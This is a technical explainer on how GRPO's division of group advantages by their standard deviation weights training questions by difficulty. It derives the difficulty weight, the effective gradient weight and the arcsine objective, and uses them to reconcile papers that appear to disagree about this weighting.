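# How Standard-Deviation Normalisation of Group Advantages Weights Questions by Difficulty

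## How group-based reinforcement learning turns right and wrong answers into an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training language models. The training program gives the model a question, samples several answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO has since become a standard way to train models on mathematics and code.

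Before GRPO uses a score, it subtracts the group's average and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The division affects how much each question counts in training, because a group whose scores hardly vary has a small divisor and so ends up with large numbers. Some published papers describe this as extra weight on very easy and very hard questions, while others describe it as extra weight on questions of middling difficulty.

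### Rewards from a checker

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by checking the answer. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or runs tests on the code written for a programming task. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a response whose reasoning is sound until a mistake in the last line gets 0, as does a nonsensical one.

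A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a question x, and the training program samples answers from that distribution. Each question therefore has a solve rate p, the probability that the current model answers it correctly in one attempt. Since the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is also the question's average reward. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, measure a model's performance by the average of p over all questions, and an algorithm that maximises this average directly is the natural baseline for GRPO. The training program can't observe p, so it samples a group of G answers and estimates p as k/G, where k is the number of correct answers.

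### The policy gradient

To raise p, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which p increases fastest. The checker is no help here, since it returns a verdict and nothing that calculus can work on. But the parameters affect p only through the probabilities of the answers. Write R(y) for the reward of answer y. Then

p = Σ π(y | x) R(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Differentiating gives Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x), and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns this into

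∇p = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model, so we can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled answer, we find the direction that raises its log-probability and multiply it by the answer's reward, then take the mean of the results. This is the policy gradient, and Ronald Williams published the basic version in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the expression into two parts, a direction that makes the sampled output more likely and a scalar for how good that output was. GRPO modifies the scalar. In the form used below, the scalar is the advantage. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strong the update is.

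A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues for treating the complete answer as a single action, rather than each token as a separate decision, because the reward arrives only at the end. The log-probability of the answer is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and all the tokens share one advantage.

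### Why a baseline does no harm

Raw rewards make a poor advantage. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the wrong answers drop out of the estimate altogether, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out, and the estimate is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward and use R(y) − b instead. It may seem that this should change what the model learns. On average it does not, because the extra term is

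b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline b from every answer's reward doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The proof requires that b not depend on the answer being scored, though b may differ from question to question.

If a question has a solve rate of 0.9, raw rewards give the nine correct answers in ten a weight of 1 and the incorrect one a weight of 0. Subtracting a baseline of b = 0.9 changes these weights to +0.1 and −0.9. The expected gradient stays the same, but the estimate now uses the incorrect answer and fluctuates less from sample to sample.

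When GRPO appeared, the established method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward and uses that prediction as b. *DeepSeekMath* objects that this network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation, and that it is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO instead sets b to the average reward of the group.

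In 2019, Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling proposed a similar baseline, the leave-one-out baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues later applied to language models. For each answer i, the baseline bᵢ is the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers, so it is independent of answer i. But the group mean μ includes the answer's own reward, which seems to break the condition in the proof.

It turns out not to matter. The rewards in the group add up to Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so μ is that sum divided by G, and subtracting it from Rᵢ leaves

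Rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G) × (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

Centring on the group mean therefore gives the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G. This factor is 7/8 with eight answers per question and 63/64 with 64. As long as all groups have the same size, every question gets the same factor, and a slightly higher learning rate (the overall step size of training) makes up for it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, state this as a proposition and conclude that, of the two operations GRPO performs on the rewards, only dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective.

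### The GRPO advantage, step by step

For one question, the program samples G answers and the checker returns the rewards R₁ to R_G. Their mean is μ = k/G. Subtracting it gives each answer a centred score, 1 − μ for a correct answer and −μ for an incorrect one. The group standard deviation σ is the square root of the average squared centred score. A share μ of the answers contributes (1 − μ)² to that average and a share 1 − μ contributes μ², and the total simplifies to μ(1 − μ). So for right-or-wrong rewards

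σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) = √(k(G − k)) / G.

(Some software computes a standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G. That enlarges every σ by the same factor and leaves the comparison between questions alone.) The advantage of answer i is then

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε).

The small constant ε guards against division by zero. *DeepSeekMath* omits it from the formula and uses the letter ε for the clipping range described below. Later descriptions include the constant under various names. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on mathematical models that use tools, writes it as δ, and the documentation of NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* gives a default of one millionth. With 0/1 rewards, the smallest non-zero σ in a group of eight is about 0.331, so a constant of that size shifts the advantages in a mixed group by roughly three parts in a million, which has no practical effect. The constant matters only when all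 the answers are right or all are wrong, because the centred scores and σ are then both zero and the constant makes the advantages zero instead of an undefined 0/0.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right once. Then μ = 0.125 and σ = √7/8, or about 0.331.

| | The correct answer | Each of the seven incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the other seven rewards | 0 | 0.143 |
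| Leave-one-out advantage | +1 | −0.143 |
| Centred score (reward minus group mean) | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Normalised advantage (centred score divided by σ) | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The third row times 7/8 gives the fourth, as the identity requires. The last row is the fourth multiplied by 1/σ, or about 3.02. This multiplier is positive and the same for all eight answers, so each advantage keeps its sign, and the lone success still has an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as each failure's. The change in scale matters because the same training step contains other groups, which can have different multipliers. A question that the model gets right four times out of eight has σ = 0.5 and a multiplier of only 2.

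The normalised update divides the centred score by the standard deviation, and the unnormalised update uses the centred score as it is. Liu and colleagues proposed the unnormalised update as part of Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It equals the leave-one-out REINFORCE update multiplied by the constant (G − 1)/G.

### What the derivations leave out

In the original experiments, reported in *DeepSeekMath*, a learned reward model scored 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. Its scores could take many values, so the shortcut σ = √(k(G − k))/G did not apply. The shortcut does apply when a checker that returns 1 or 0 replaces the reward model, as is now typical when researchers train models to reason.

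The derivations in the following sections leave out two parts of the full GRPO objective, clipping and the KL penalty. A program may take several update steps on each batch of sampled answers, and clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's token probabilities far from their values at sampling time. If the program takes only one step per batch, clipping has no effect because the probabilities have not yet changed. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* used one update per round of sampling but kept the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04. Hugging Face's documentation page *GRPO Trainer* lists one update per batch and no KL penalty as the defaults in the widely used TRL library, so leaving both out describes a common configuration fairly well.

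The original GRPO objective also applies response-length normalisation, dividing each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A short correct answer is therefore reinforced more per token than a long one, and a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate bias from the division by σ, and Dr. GRPO removes both. When an experiment compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO as a whole, it is therefore harder to tell how much each change contributes to the result.

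### Dividing by group or by batch

Rescaling advantages by their standard deviation was a familiar step in reinforcement learning before DeepSeek used it, but the standard deviation usually came from a whole batch of data. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) tested it among more than 50 implementation choices by training over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. They normalised within each minibatch (the portion of data used for one gradient step) and found that it did not seem to affect performance much. Their result does not carry over to GRPO, because a divisor shared by all the data in a step rescales the step as a whole, whereas GRPO computes a separate divisor for each question.

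Of the two groups of eight from above, the first has one correct answer and the second has four. Dividing each group's centred scores by that group's standard deviation gives +2.65 and −0.38 in the first group and +1 and −1 in the second. The first group's multiplier is about one and a half times the second's. If the two groups make up the entire batch, five of the sixteen rewards are 1, and their standard deviation is about 0.464. Dividing both groups' centred scores by that number gives +1.89 and −0.27 in the first group and +1.08 and −1.08 in the second. Both multipliers are now 2.16, so the division doesn't change the weight of one question relative to the other.

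The documentation page *REINFORCE++*, from another training library, SWIFT, describes a batch-level option that subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation of the original rewards across the batch, as in the calculation above. One could instead divide by the standard deviation of the centred scores, which is about 0.424 in this example. The choice changes only the size of the step, since every question in the batch still has the same divisor. The divisor does vary between batches, so batch-level normalisation is not quite equivalent to having none.

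Hugging Face offers a single setting for dividing by the standard deviation of the group, dividing by that of the batch, or not dividing at all. It warns that without division, the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the rewards and the make-up of the batch. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports trying all three and settling on the minibatch version, citing the concern of Liu and colleagues that a separate divisor for each question biases training by difficulty.

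## How much weight each question receives, with and without the division

The division by σ multiplies each group's advantages by 1/σ, which is about 3.02 when one answer in eight is correct and 2 when four in eight are. Which questions gain weight depends on the unit used to measure the update. Nearly solved and nearly hopeless questions carry the most weight under GRPO if the update is measured in multiples of the gradient of the question's solve rate, but the least if it is measured in multiples of the contrast between the question's correct and incorrect answers. Papers that seem to contradict each other on this point have mostly just used different units.

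From here on, we use "score" in its statistical sense, to mean the gradient of an answer's log-probability, ∇log π(y | x). The score is a direction in parameter space and does not depend on the checker's verdict. To avoid confusion, we now call Rᵢ − μ the centred reward instead of the centred score.

### Counting in units of the solve-rate gradient

Take a group so large that its share of correct answers is practically p and its standard deviation practically √(p(1−p)). The advantage of an answer y is then (R(y) − p)/√(p(1−p)), and the average update is

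E[(R(y) − p) ∇log π(y | x)] / √(p(1−p)) = ∇p / √(p(1−p)),

where E stands for the average over answers drawn from the model. The numerator on the left is the policy gradient with p as its baseline, and a baseline leaves the average at ∇p. The divisor is the same for every answer to the question, so it passes straight through the average. Without the division, the result is ∇p.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the same equation in the opposite direction. They differentiate 2·arcsin(√p) and find the GRPO advantage in the result.

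The difficulty weight of the normalised update is 1/√(p(1−p)). Its minimum is 2, at p = 0.5, and it rises as p approaches 0 or 1. The unnormalised update has a difficulty weight of 1 for every question. Only the ratios between questions' weights matter here, since a change in the learning rate could cancel the factor of 2.

The difficulty weight determines how the update trades one question's solve rate against another's. Suppose a small change to the parameters would raise the solve rate of a hard question from 0.1 by one percentage point and lower that of a middling question from 0.5 by 1.3 points. The average solve rate would fall, so plain gradient ascent on it moves away from this change. The normalised update multiplies each point by 3.33 at p = 0.1 and by 2 at p = 0.5. The weighted gain is 3.33 and the weighted loss is 2.6, so GRPO moves towards the change. Because questions share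 parameters, the weighting matters whenever a change that raises one question's solve rate lowers another's.

Real groups are small, which raises the worry that the division might also bend each question's update away from ∇p. On average it does not. Davis and Recht prove this for every advantage that depends only on whether the answer is correct and on how many of the others are. Fix the number s of correct answers among the other G − 1, and let the advantage be b if the answer in hand is correct and a if it is wrong. The average contribution of that answer is

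b × (sum of ∇π over correct answers) + a × (sum of ∇π over wrong answers).

The first sum is ∇p, and the second is −∇p because the probability of a wrong answer is 1 − p. The contribution is therefore (b − a)∇p, and averaging over s gives another multiple of ∇p.

Without the division, b − a equals (G − 1)/G for every s, so the factor multiplying ∇p is the same for every question. With the division, b − a varies with s, and the factor depends on both p and G, approaching 1/√(p(1−p)) as G grows. The division therefore changes the size of each question's expected update but not its direction. It can still change the direction of the sum over many questions, because it changes their relative weights.

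### Counting in units of the contrast

Each training step uses one sampled group per question, and an exact formula holds for that group without averaging over groups. Let s̄₊ be the mean score of the k correct answers and s̄₋ the mean score of the G − k wrong ones. The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the contrast, and a step along it makes the group's correct answers more likely relative to its wrong ones.

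Begin without the division. The update is the mean over the group of advantage times score. A share μ of the answers has advantage 1 − μ, and a share 1 − μ has advantage −μ, so the update is

μ(1 − μ) s̄₊ − (1 − μ)μ s̄₋ = μ(1 − μ)(s̄₊ − s̄₋) = σ²(s̄₊ − s̄₋).

GRPO divides every advantage in the group by σ, which leaves

σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋).

Bay and Yearick call this second formula the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any model and for mixed groups of any size. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Thrampoulidis and colleagues had earlier presented the two expressions side by side and called the factors multiplying the contrast "effective gradient weights".

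GRPO's update is proportional to σ even though GRPO divides by σ, because the centred rewards already contribute a factor of σ² and the division removes only one factor of σ. The σ² factor is small when nearly all answers in a group are correct or nearly all are incorrect, since the majority then have centred rewards close to zero and the minority are few.

In the group with one correct answer in eight, the normalised advantages are +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. The success makes up an eighth of the group, so s̄₊ enters the update with weight 2.65/8, or 0.331. The failures make up seven eighths, so s̄₋ enters with weight −0.38 × 7/8, which has the same size. That size is σ, and without the division it is σ², or 0.109. In the group with four correct answers, the weights have size 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it.

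### Where p(1−p) comes in

The two counts must agree, and the link between them is a formula for ∇p. In a large group, s̄₊ and s̄₋ settle at fixed averages, m₊ for correct answers and m₋ for wrong ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, only correct answers contribute to the policy gradient, and they make up a share p of all answers, so ∇p = p m₊. The average score over all answers is zero, which was the reason a baseline does no harm. Hence

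p m₊ + (1 − p) m₋ = 0.

Solving for m₋ and subtracting gives m₊ − m₋ = m₊/(1 − p), and therefore

∇p = p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋).

When the gradient of the solve rate p is written as a contrast, the contrast is multiplied by p(1−p). This factor is the effective gradient weight of the unnormalised update, and it comes from the algebra rather than from a design decision. The normalised update multiplies ∇p by 1/√(p(1−p)), so the weight on the contrast becomes √(p(1−p)).

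Dividing the solve-rate gradient ∇p by p(1−p) gives the gradient of log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of a correct answer. An update's difficulty weight is therefore its size per unit of solve-rate gradient, and its effective gradient weight is its size per unit of log-odds gradient. The same change in log-odds changes the solve rate much less when p is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 1/2. For example, doubling the odds raises a 1% solve rate to about 2% and a 50% solve rate to about 67%, a gain about seventeen times as large.

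The table gives both weights at four solve rates, each with its percentage of the value at p = 0.5.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty weight with the division, 1/√(p(1−p)) | 2.00 (100%) | 3.33 (167%) | 4.59 (229%) | 10.05 (503%) |
| Difficulty weight without the division | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Effective gradient weight with the division, √(p(1−p)) | 0.500 (100%) | 0.300 (60%) | 0.218 (44%) | 0.0995 (20%) |
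| Effective gradient weight without the division, p(1−p) | 0.250 (100%) | 0.0900 (36%) | 0.0475 (19%) | 0.0099 (4%) |

Within any column, the division multiplies the difficulty weight and the effective gradient weight by the same number. At p = 0.1 that number is 3.33, so the difficulty weight goes from 1 to 3.33 and the effective gradient weight from 0.09 to 0.3. But with the division, the difficulty weight rises as questions get harder, while the effective gradient weight falls.

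### Three descriptions of GRPO

Liu and colleagues introduced the phrase "question-level difficulty bias" in the paper that proposed Dr. GRPO. They say GRPO gives higher weights to questions that are too easy or too hard, with rewards almost all 1 or almost all 0, because the standard deviation of those rewards is low. They regard the centred reward as the unbiased advantage and describe GRPO's advantage as a reweighted version of it, so the weight they mean is 1/σ, the first row of the table.

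Two months later, in *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same term, "difficulty bias", for the opposite complaint, that GRPO gives "disproportionately small weights" to questions that are too easy or too hard. They argue that if the model finds one correct solution in ten attempts, it should learn from that solution, and that a question it solves nine times in ten still leaves mistakes to correct.

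The complaint rests on their Proposition 1, which rewrites the GRPO objective as an average over questions of

√(p(1−p)) × (mean of a quantity s⁺ over correct answers − mean of a quantity s⁻ over wrong answers).

The proof follows the same steps as the calculation for a single group. A correct answer occurs with probability p and has advantage √((1−p)/p), while a wrong answer occurs with probability 1 − p and has advantage −√(p/(1−p)). In both cases, the probability times the advantage has absolute value √(p(1−p)), which can be factored out.

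The proposition also covers clipping, which the single-step analysis above does not. GRPO clips the ratio between an answer's new and old token probabilities but not the advantage that multiplies it, so the advantage still factors out and the clip ends up inside s⁺ and s⁻. In the proposition, p is the solve rate of the model that sampled the answers, so the factor √(p(1−p)) stays fixed while the program takes several steps on one batch. Li and colleagues find the same factor in DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the division, and p(1−p) in Dr. GRPO. Their weight is the effective gradient weight, shown in the third row of the table for GRPO and the fourth for Dr. GRPO.

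Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) give a third diagnosis in *Harder Is Better*, which proposed the method DGPO. They measure the magnitude of a question's update by summing the absolute values of the advantages in its group. The k correct answers contribute k(1 − μ)/σ = Gσ, and the wrong answers contribute the same amount. The total, 2Gσ, is largest when the group is evenly split between correct and wrong answers, and shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. From this they conclude that GRPO suppresses updates on harder questions.

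Applied to the two groups of eight from the previous section, the three measures come out as follows.

| Paper | What it measures | One correct in eight | Four correct in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Multiplier on the centred rewards, 1/σ | 3.02 | 2 |
| Li and colleagues | Factor in front of the contrast, σ | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| Dai and colleagues | Sum of absolute advantages, 2Gσ | 5.29 | 8 |

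All three rows follow from the same σ and are algebraically correct. Liu and colleagues compare two algorithms on the same question. Dividing by σ triples the update from the lopsided group but only doubles the update from the even one. Li and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, compare two questions under the same algorithm. With the division, the lopsided group still has the smaller factor in front of its contrast.

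Whether GRPO gives too much or too little weight to very easy and very hard questions depends on which weighting counts as neutral. If every percentage point of solve rate should count the same, plain ascent is neutral and GRPO overweights these questions. If every unit of log-odds should count the same, the neutral rule multiplies the contrast by a constant, and GRPO underweights them. The choice between the two isn't a mathematical one, though average solve rate has the practical advantage of being what researchers usually report.

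Later papers have tended to give only one of the two weights. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, a 2026 paper on questions that a model nearly always solves, repeats the derivation of Li and colleagues and concludes that such questions receive "vanishing weight". *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives the weight as (p(1−p))^(−1/2) and describes the division as favouring nearly unanimous groups over more mixed ones. Both papers describe the same algorithm, but the first refers to the effective gradient weight, which approaches zero as p approaches 0, and the second to the difficulty weight, which grows without limit.

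*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives √(p(1−p)) as the magnitude of a single gradient step. It also uses a third measure, which is how far training could move the model on a question in the long run. This is the distance between the starting model and the model that would be optimal under a KL penalty of strength β. The leading term of this distance is p(1−p)/(2β²) with 0/1 rewards but 1/(2β²) with GRPO's standardised rewards, regardless of difficulty, for every question that the model sometimes but not always solves.

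### Advantages of single answers

Looking at single answers causes some of the confusion. Mroueh's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the analysis that inspired Proposition 1, treats correct and wrong answers separately. When the solve rate p is below one half, GRPO reinforces a success more strongly than it penalises a failure, and above one half it does the opposite. At p = 0.01, a correct answer has an advantage of about +9.95 and a wrong one about −0.10.

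On a hard question where only one answer in a hundred is correct, that answer receives an advantage of nearly 10. Multiplying the advantage by the answer's frequency gives a total weight of only 0.0995, the same as the total for the wrong answers. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calculates the total weight on correct and on wrong answers separately for a range of algorithms. Each total is √(p(1−p)) for GRPO and p(1−p) for Dr. GRPO.

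After division by the standard deviation σ, advantages are smaller on average in a lopsided group than in an evenly split one. When eight answers split one to seven, the lone answer has an advantage of magnitude 2.65 and the other seven have 0.38 each, for an average of 0.66, compared with 1 for every answer in an even group. Only the multiplier 1/σ and the rarest answer's advantage are larger in the lopsided group. A common paraphrase of Liu and colleagues gets this wrong. For example, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says that very easy and very hard questions get "systematically larger advantage magnitudes" than evenly split ones.

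### Factor and length

The formulas give only the factor that multiplies the contrast. The length of the update also depends on the length of the contrast, which can vary from question to question, though Dai and colleagues speak of "update magnitude" and Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update. In the simplified model that Bay and Yearick use for most of their analysis, a question has a single parameter and the contrast is always 1, so the factor equals the length of the update, but this isn't guaranteed for a language model.

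Dai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the sum of absolute advantages is an upper bound and a proxy. They expect the bound to be nearly tight because the contributions of all answers to a question should point in similar directions, and because the lengths of the scores should vary much less than the advantages do.

To see how much depends on the first assumption, consider the opposite extreme, where the scores of different answers all have length c but are at right angles to one another. The squares of the normalised advantages in a mixed group always add up to G, so by Pythagoras the update has length c/√G, whether one answer in eight is correct or four. Without the division, the length is σc/√G, so the group with one correct answer has the shorter update.

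Scores in a real model presumably fall somewhere between these cases, with each update partly a shared direction and partly sampling noise. The claim that GRPO makes smaller updates on hard questions is therefore a plausible guess about the updates' lengths, supported by an exact result about their factors. Liu and colleagues' claim doesn't depend on a guess about lengths, because the normalised and unnormalised updates for a given group contain the same contrast, so the ratio between them is exactly 1/σ.

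### Does dropping the division even things out?

By Li and colleagues' own measure, the weight p(1−p) that they derive for Dr. GRPO does not mitigate the imbalance between questions in the sense that matters for training. They nonetheless remark that it "mitigates but does not eliminate" the imbalance.

With the division, the factor multiplying the contrast for a question at p = 0.1 is 60% of the factor for a question at p = 0.5. Without the division, it is 36%. At p = 0.05 the percentages are 44 and 19, and at p = 0.01 they are 20 and 4. Removing the division squares each question's weight relative to a question at p = 0.5, which makes every relative weight below 1 smaller. The imbalance that Li and colleagues object to therefore grows at every solve rate other than one half.

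The remark holds if the factors are compared in absolute terms at the same learning rate. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the factor falls by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 with the division and by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 without it, so p(1−p) is the lower and flatter curve on a plot. But that difference comes from the overall scale, which the learning rate sets anyway. If the learning rate of the unnormalised update is doubled, both methods have a factor of 0.5 at p = 0.5, and the unnormalised factor falls to 0.18 at p = 0.1. Its gap is then 0.32, compared with 0.20 with the division.

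In a batch of one question at p = 0.5 and one at p = 0.05, the harder question receives 30% of the total weight with the division and 16% without it. If Li and colleagues' diagnosis is right, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, is worse than GRPO.

The remedies differ accordingly, as we can see by dividing the centred rewards by σ^a. In large groups, this gives a difficulty weight of (p(1−p))^(−a/2) and an effective gradient weight of (p(1−p))^(1−a/2).

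- With a = 0 there is no division, and every question has the same difficulty weight. This is Dr. GRPO.
- With a = 1 the rule is GRPO.
- With a = 2 the divisor is the variance, and every question has the same factor in front of its contrast.

GRPO, with a = 1, is halfway between the two notions of neutrality, so critics from both sides can call it biased. Liu and colleagues want to move a to 0. Li and colleagues want to remove the factor in front of the contrast, which amounts to moving a to 2. Davis and Recht note that dividing by the variance yields an objective close to the log-odds, as the formula for the contrast suggests. DGPO starts from the same scaling, up to a constant, because it divides by the mean absolute deviation, which is 2σ² for 0/1 rewards.

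### Both ends of the scale

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves p(1−p) unchanged, so the weights in the table also apply to solve rates of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A question that the model gets right 99 times in a hundred has a difficulty weight of 10.05, the same as one it gets right once in a hundred. The division therefore gives extra weight to easy questions as well as hard ones.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with maximum likelihood, which maximises the average of log p and so weights questions by 1/p. On hard questions, GRPO behaves like a milder version of maximum likelihood, with a weight of roughly 1/√p, between 1/p and the weight of 1 in plain ascent. The resemblance doesn't extend to easy questions, since the weight 1/p falls from 10 at p = 0.1 to 1.11 at p = 0.9, while GRPO's weight is 3.33 at both.

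The same qualification applies to the complaint that GRPO neglects hard questions, because a weighting that treats p and 1 − p identically can't penalise difficulty as such. Dai and colleagues state in their paper that the suppression affects easier and harder questions alike, though their case for a remedy concerns the harder ones. In their conference slides, they mention only the harder ones.

Questions at the two ends of the difficulty range receive the same total weight, but they differ in which answers have the large advantages. On a hard question these are the rare successes, so the update mainly reinforces something the model seldom does, while on an easy question they are the rare failures, so the update mainly discourages an occasional mistake.

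A question's weight also changes during training. If its solve rate p rises from 0.05 to 0.95, its difficulty weight falls from 4.59 to 2 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 4.59. As training raises solve rates across the data, the extra weight moves from questions that the model mostly fails to questions that it mostly solves.

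## The objective that the division implies

When groups are large, the normalised update for a question is on average ∇p/√(p(1−p)). This is the gradient of a function of p, whereas the unnormalised update is the gradient of p itself. Integrating the difficulty weight 1/√(p(1−p)) with respect to p gives that function. GRPO performs gradient ascent on the function's average across questions instead of on the average solve rate.

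### Integrating the weight

By the chain rule, the gradient of any function F(p) is F′(p)∇p. We therefore need an F whose derivative is 1/√(p(1−p)). Substitute p = sin²φ. Then √(p(1−p)) = sin φ cos φ and dp = 2 sin φ cos φ dφ, so the integral of dp/√(p(1−p)) becomes the integral of 2 dφ, which is 2φ. Since φ = arcsin(√p),

F(p) = 2·arcsin(√p),

up to a constant. The average of this function over all questions is the arcsine objective. Without the division the difficulty weight is 1, which integrates to p.

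Thrampoulidis and colleagues reach the same function from the effective gradient weights. Suppose an update adds the mean score of the correct answers with weight ω₊(p) and subtracts the mean score of the wrong ones with weight ω₋(p). In large groups it then climbs a function F with

F′(p) = ω₊(p)/p + ω₋(p)/(1 − p).

For GRPO, both weights are √(p(1−p)), and the right-hand side simplifies to 1/√(p(1−p)). The effective gradient weight and the difficulty weight therefore imply the same objective, even though they led different papers to describe GRPO in opposite ways. The formula also covers raw rewards without a baseline, where ω₊ = p and ω₋ = 0. This gives F′(p) = 1, as expected, since a baseline doesn't change the average update.

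The arcsine objective, 2·arcsin(√p), is the function whose gradient the updates follow on average when the training program samples from the current model and takes one step per batch. No training program computes the function itself. Thrampoulidis and colleagues distinguish it from the formula that *DeepSeekMath* gives as the GRPO objective, which averages over answers from an earlier version of the model and treats the advantages as fixed numbers.

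The derivation also replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with their true values and sets the small constant ε to zero. Small groups change the curve's shape, as the next section explains. Davis and Recht plot the effect of ε and find that the curve straightens towards p as ε grows. A large ε makes the divisor nearly the same for every question, but the usual default is far too small to do this.

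### What the objective rewards

We can picture the function using a half-circle with a diameter of length 1. If we mark p as a distance from the left end of the diameter and go straight up to the arc, the angle at the centre between the left end and that point is 2·arcsin(√p) radians. It runs from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1. The arc is almost vertical near either end, so a short step along the diameter there covers a long stretch of arc.

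| Change in one question's solve rate | Gain in summed solve rate | 2·arcsin(√p) before and after | Gain in summed arcsine objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.451 to 0.644 | 0.192 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.571 to 1.671 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.498 to 2.691 | 0.192 |

If there is only enough training time for one of these improvements, the average solve rate gives no reason to choose between them. The first and third each raise the arcsine objective almost twice as much as the second. The objective can also rise while the average falls, as in the trade-off from the previous section, where raising the hard question's solve rate from 0.05 to 0.10 can offset a 9.5-point fall from 0.50 on the middling one.

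### Variance stabilisation

Statisticians used this function to handle proportions long before GRPO. The share of correct answers in a group, k/G, has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/G) across groups. With 64 answers, that is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 but 0.027 at p = 0.05, so the same gap between two observed shares can be noise near p = 0.5 and a real difference near 0 or 1.

Applying a smooth function F to k/G multiplies small deviations by about F′(p), so the standard deviation of F(k/G) is roughly F′(p)·√(p(1−p)/G). With F(p) = 2·arcsin(√p), the derivative cancels the square root and leaves 1/√G, which for 64 answers is 0.125 at both solve rates. F is called a variance-stabilising transform because this variance doesn't depend on p. The approximation fails when p is so extreme that nearly every group is all correct or all wrong.

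The arcsine objective thus measures progress in units of the noise in k/G. With 64 answers, the gain from 0.05 to 0.10 is about 1.5 standard deviations, and the gain from 0.50 to 0.55 is about 0.8. This doesn't justify GRPO, because a gain isn't worth more just because it is easier to detect. Stabilising the variance of an estimate of F(p) also doesn't obviously stabilise training, which follows gradients. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave that link as an open problem.

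### Is the division a bias?

Liu and colleagues call the effect of the division a bias. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The goal of training is the highest possible average solve rate.
2. The division multiplies the gradients of different questions by different factors, so the average update no longer follows the gradient of the average solve rate.
3. Training with the division therefore pursues something else.

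The claim about the gradient is a theorem. Thrampoulidis and colleagues accept it, noting in a footnote that the division makes GRPO's update a biased estimator of the solve-rate gradient. But an estimator is biased only relative to a target, and in the large-group limit the same update is an unbiased estimator of the gradient of the arcsine objective. Anyone who treats the bias as a flaw therefore has to defend the average solve rate as the goal.

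One reason to maximise the average solve rate is that researchers usually report it. But they report it for test questions, while the update uses training questions, and maximising the average on the training set is not necessarily the best way to raise it on other questions. The average also depends on which questions are in the dataset. If somebody adds fifty near-copies of one question, plain ascent gives that kind of question about fifty times the weight, and few people would call the new weighting neutral.

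Even if we grant the goal, the difference between the two objectives may matter less than it seems to. Davis and Recht point out that 2·arcsin(√p) rises whenever p does. With a single training question, whatever raises one therefore raises the other, and the two problems are the same. With many questions, a model expressive enough to solve them all maximises both objectives by putting all its probability on correct answers to every question. The division can then affect only the path to that point, including which questions improve first and how much each has improved if training stops early.

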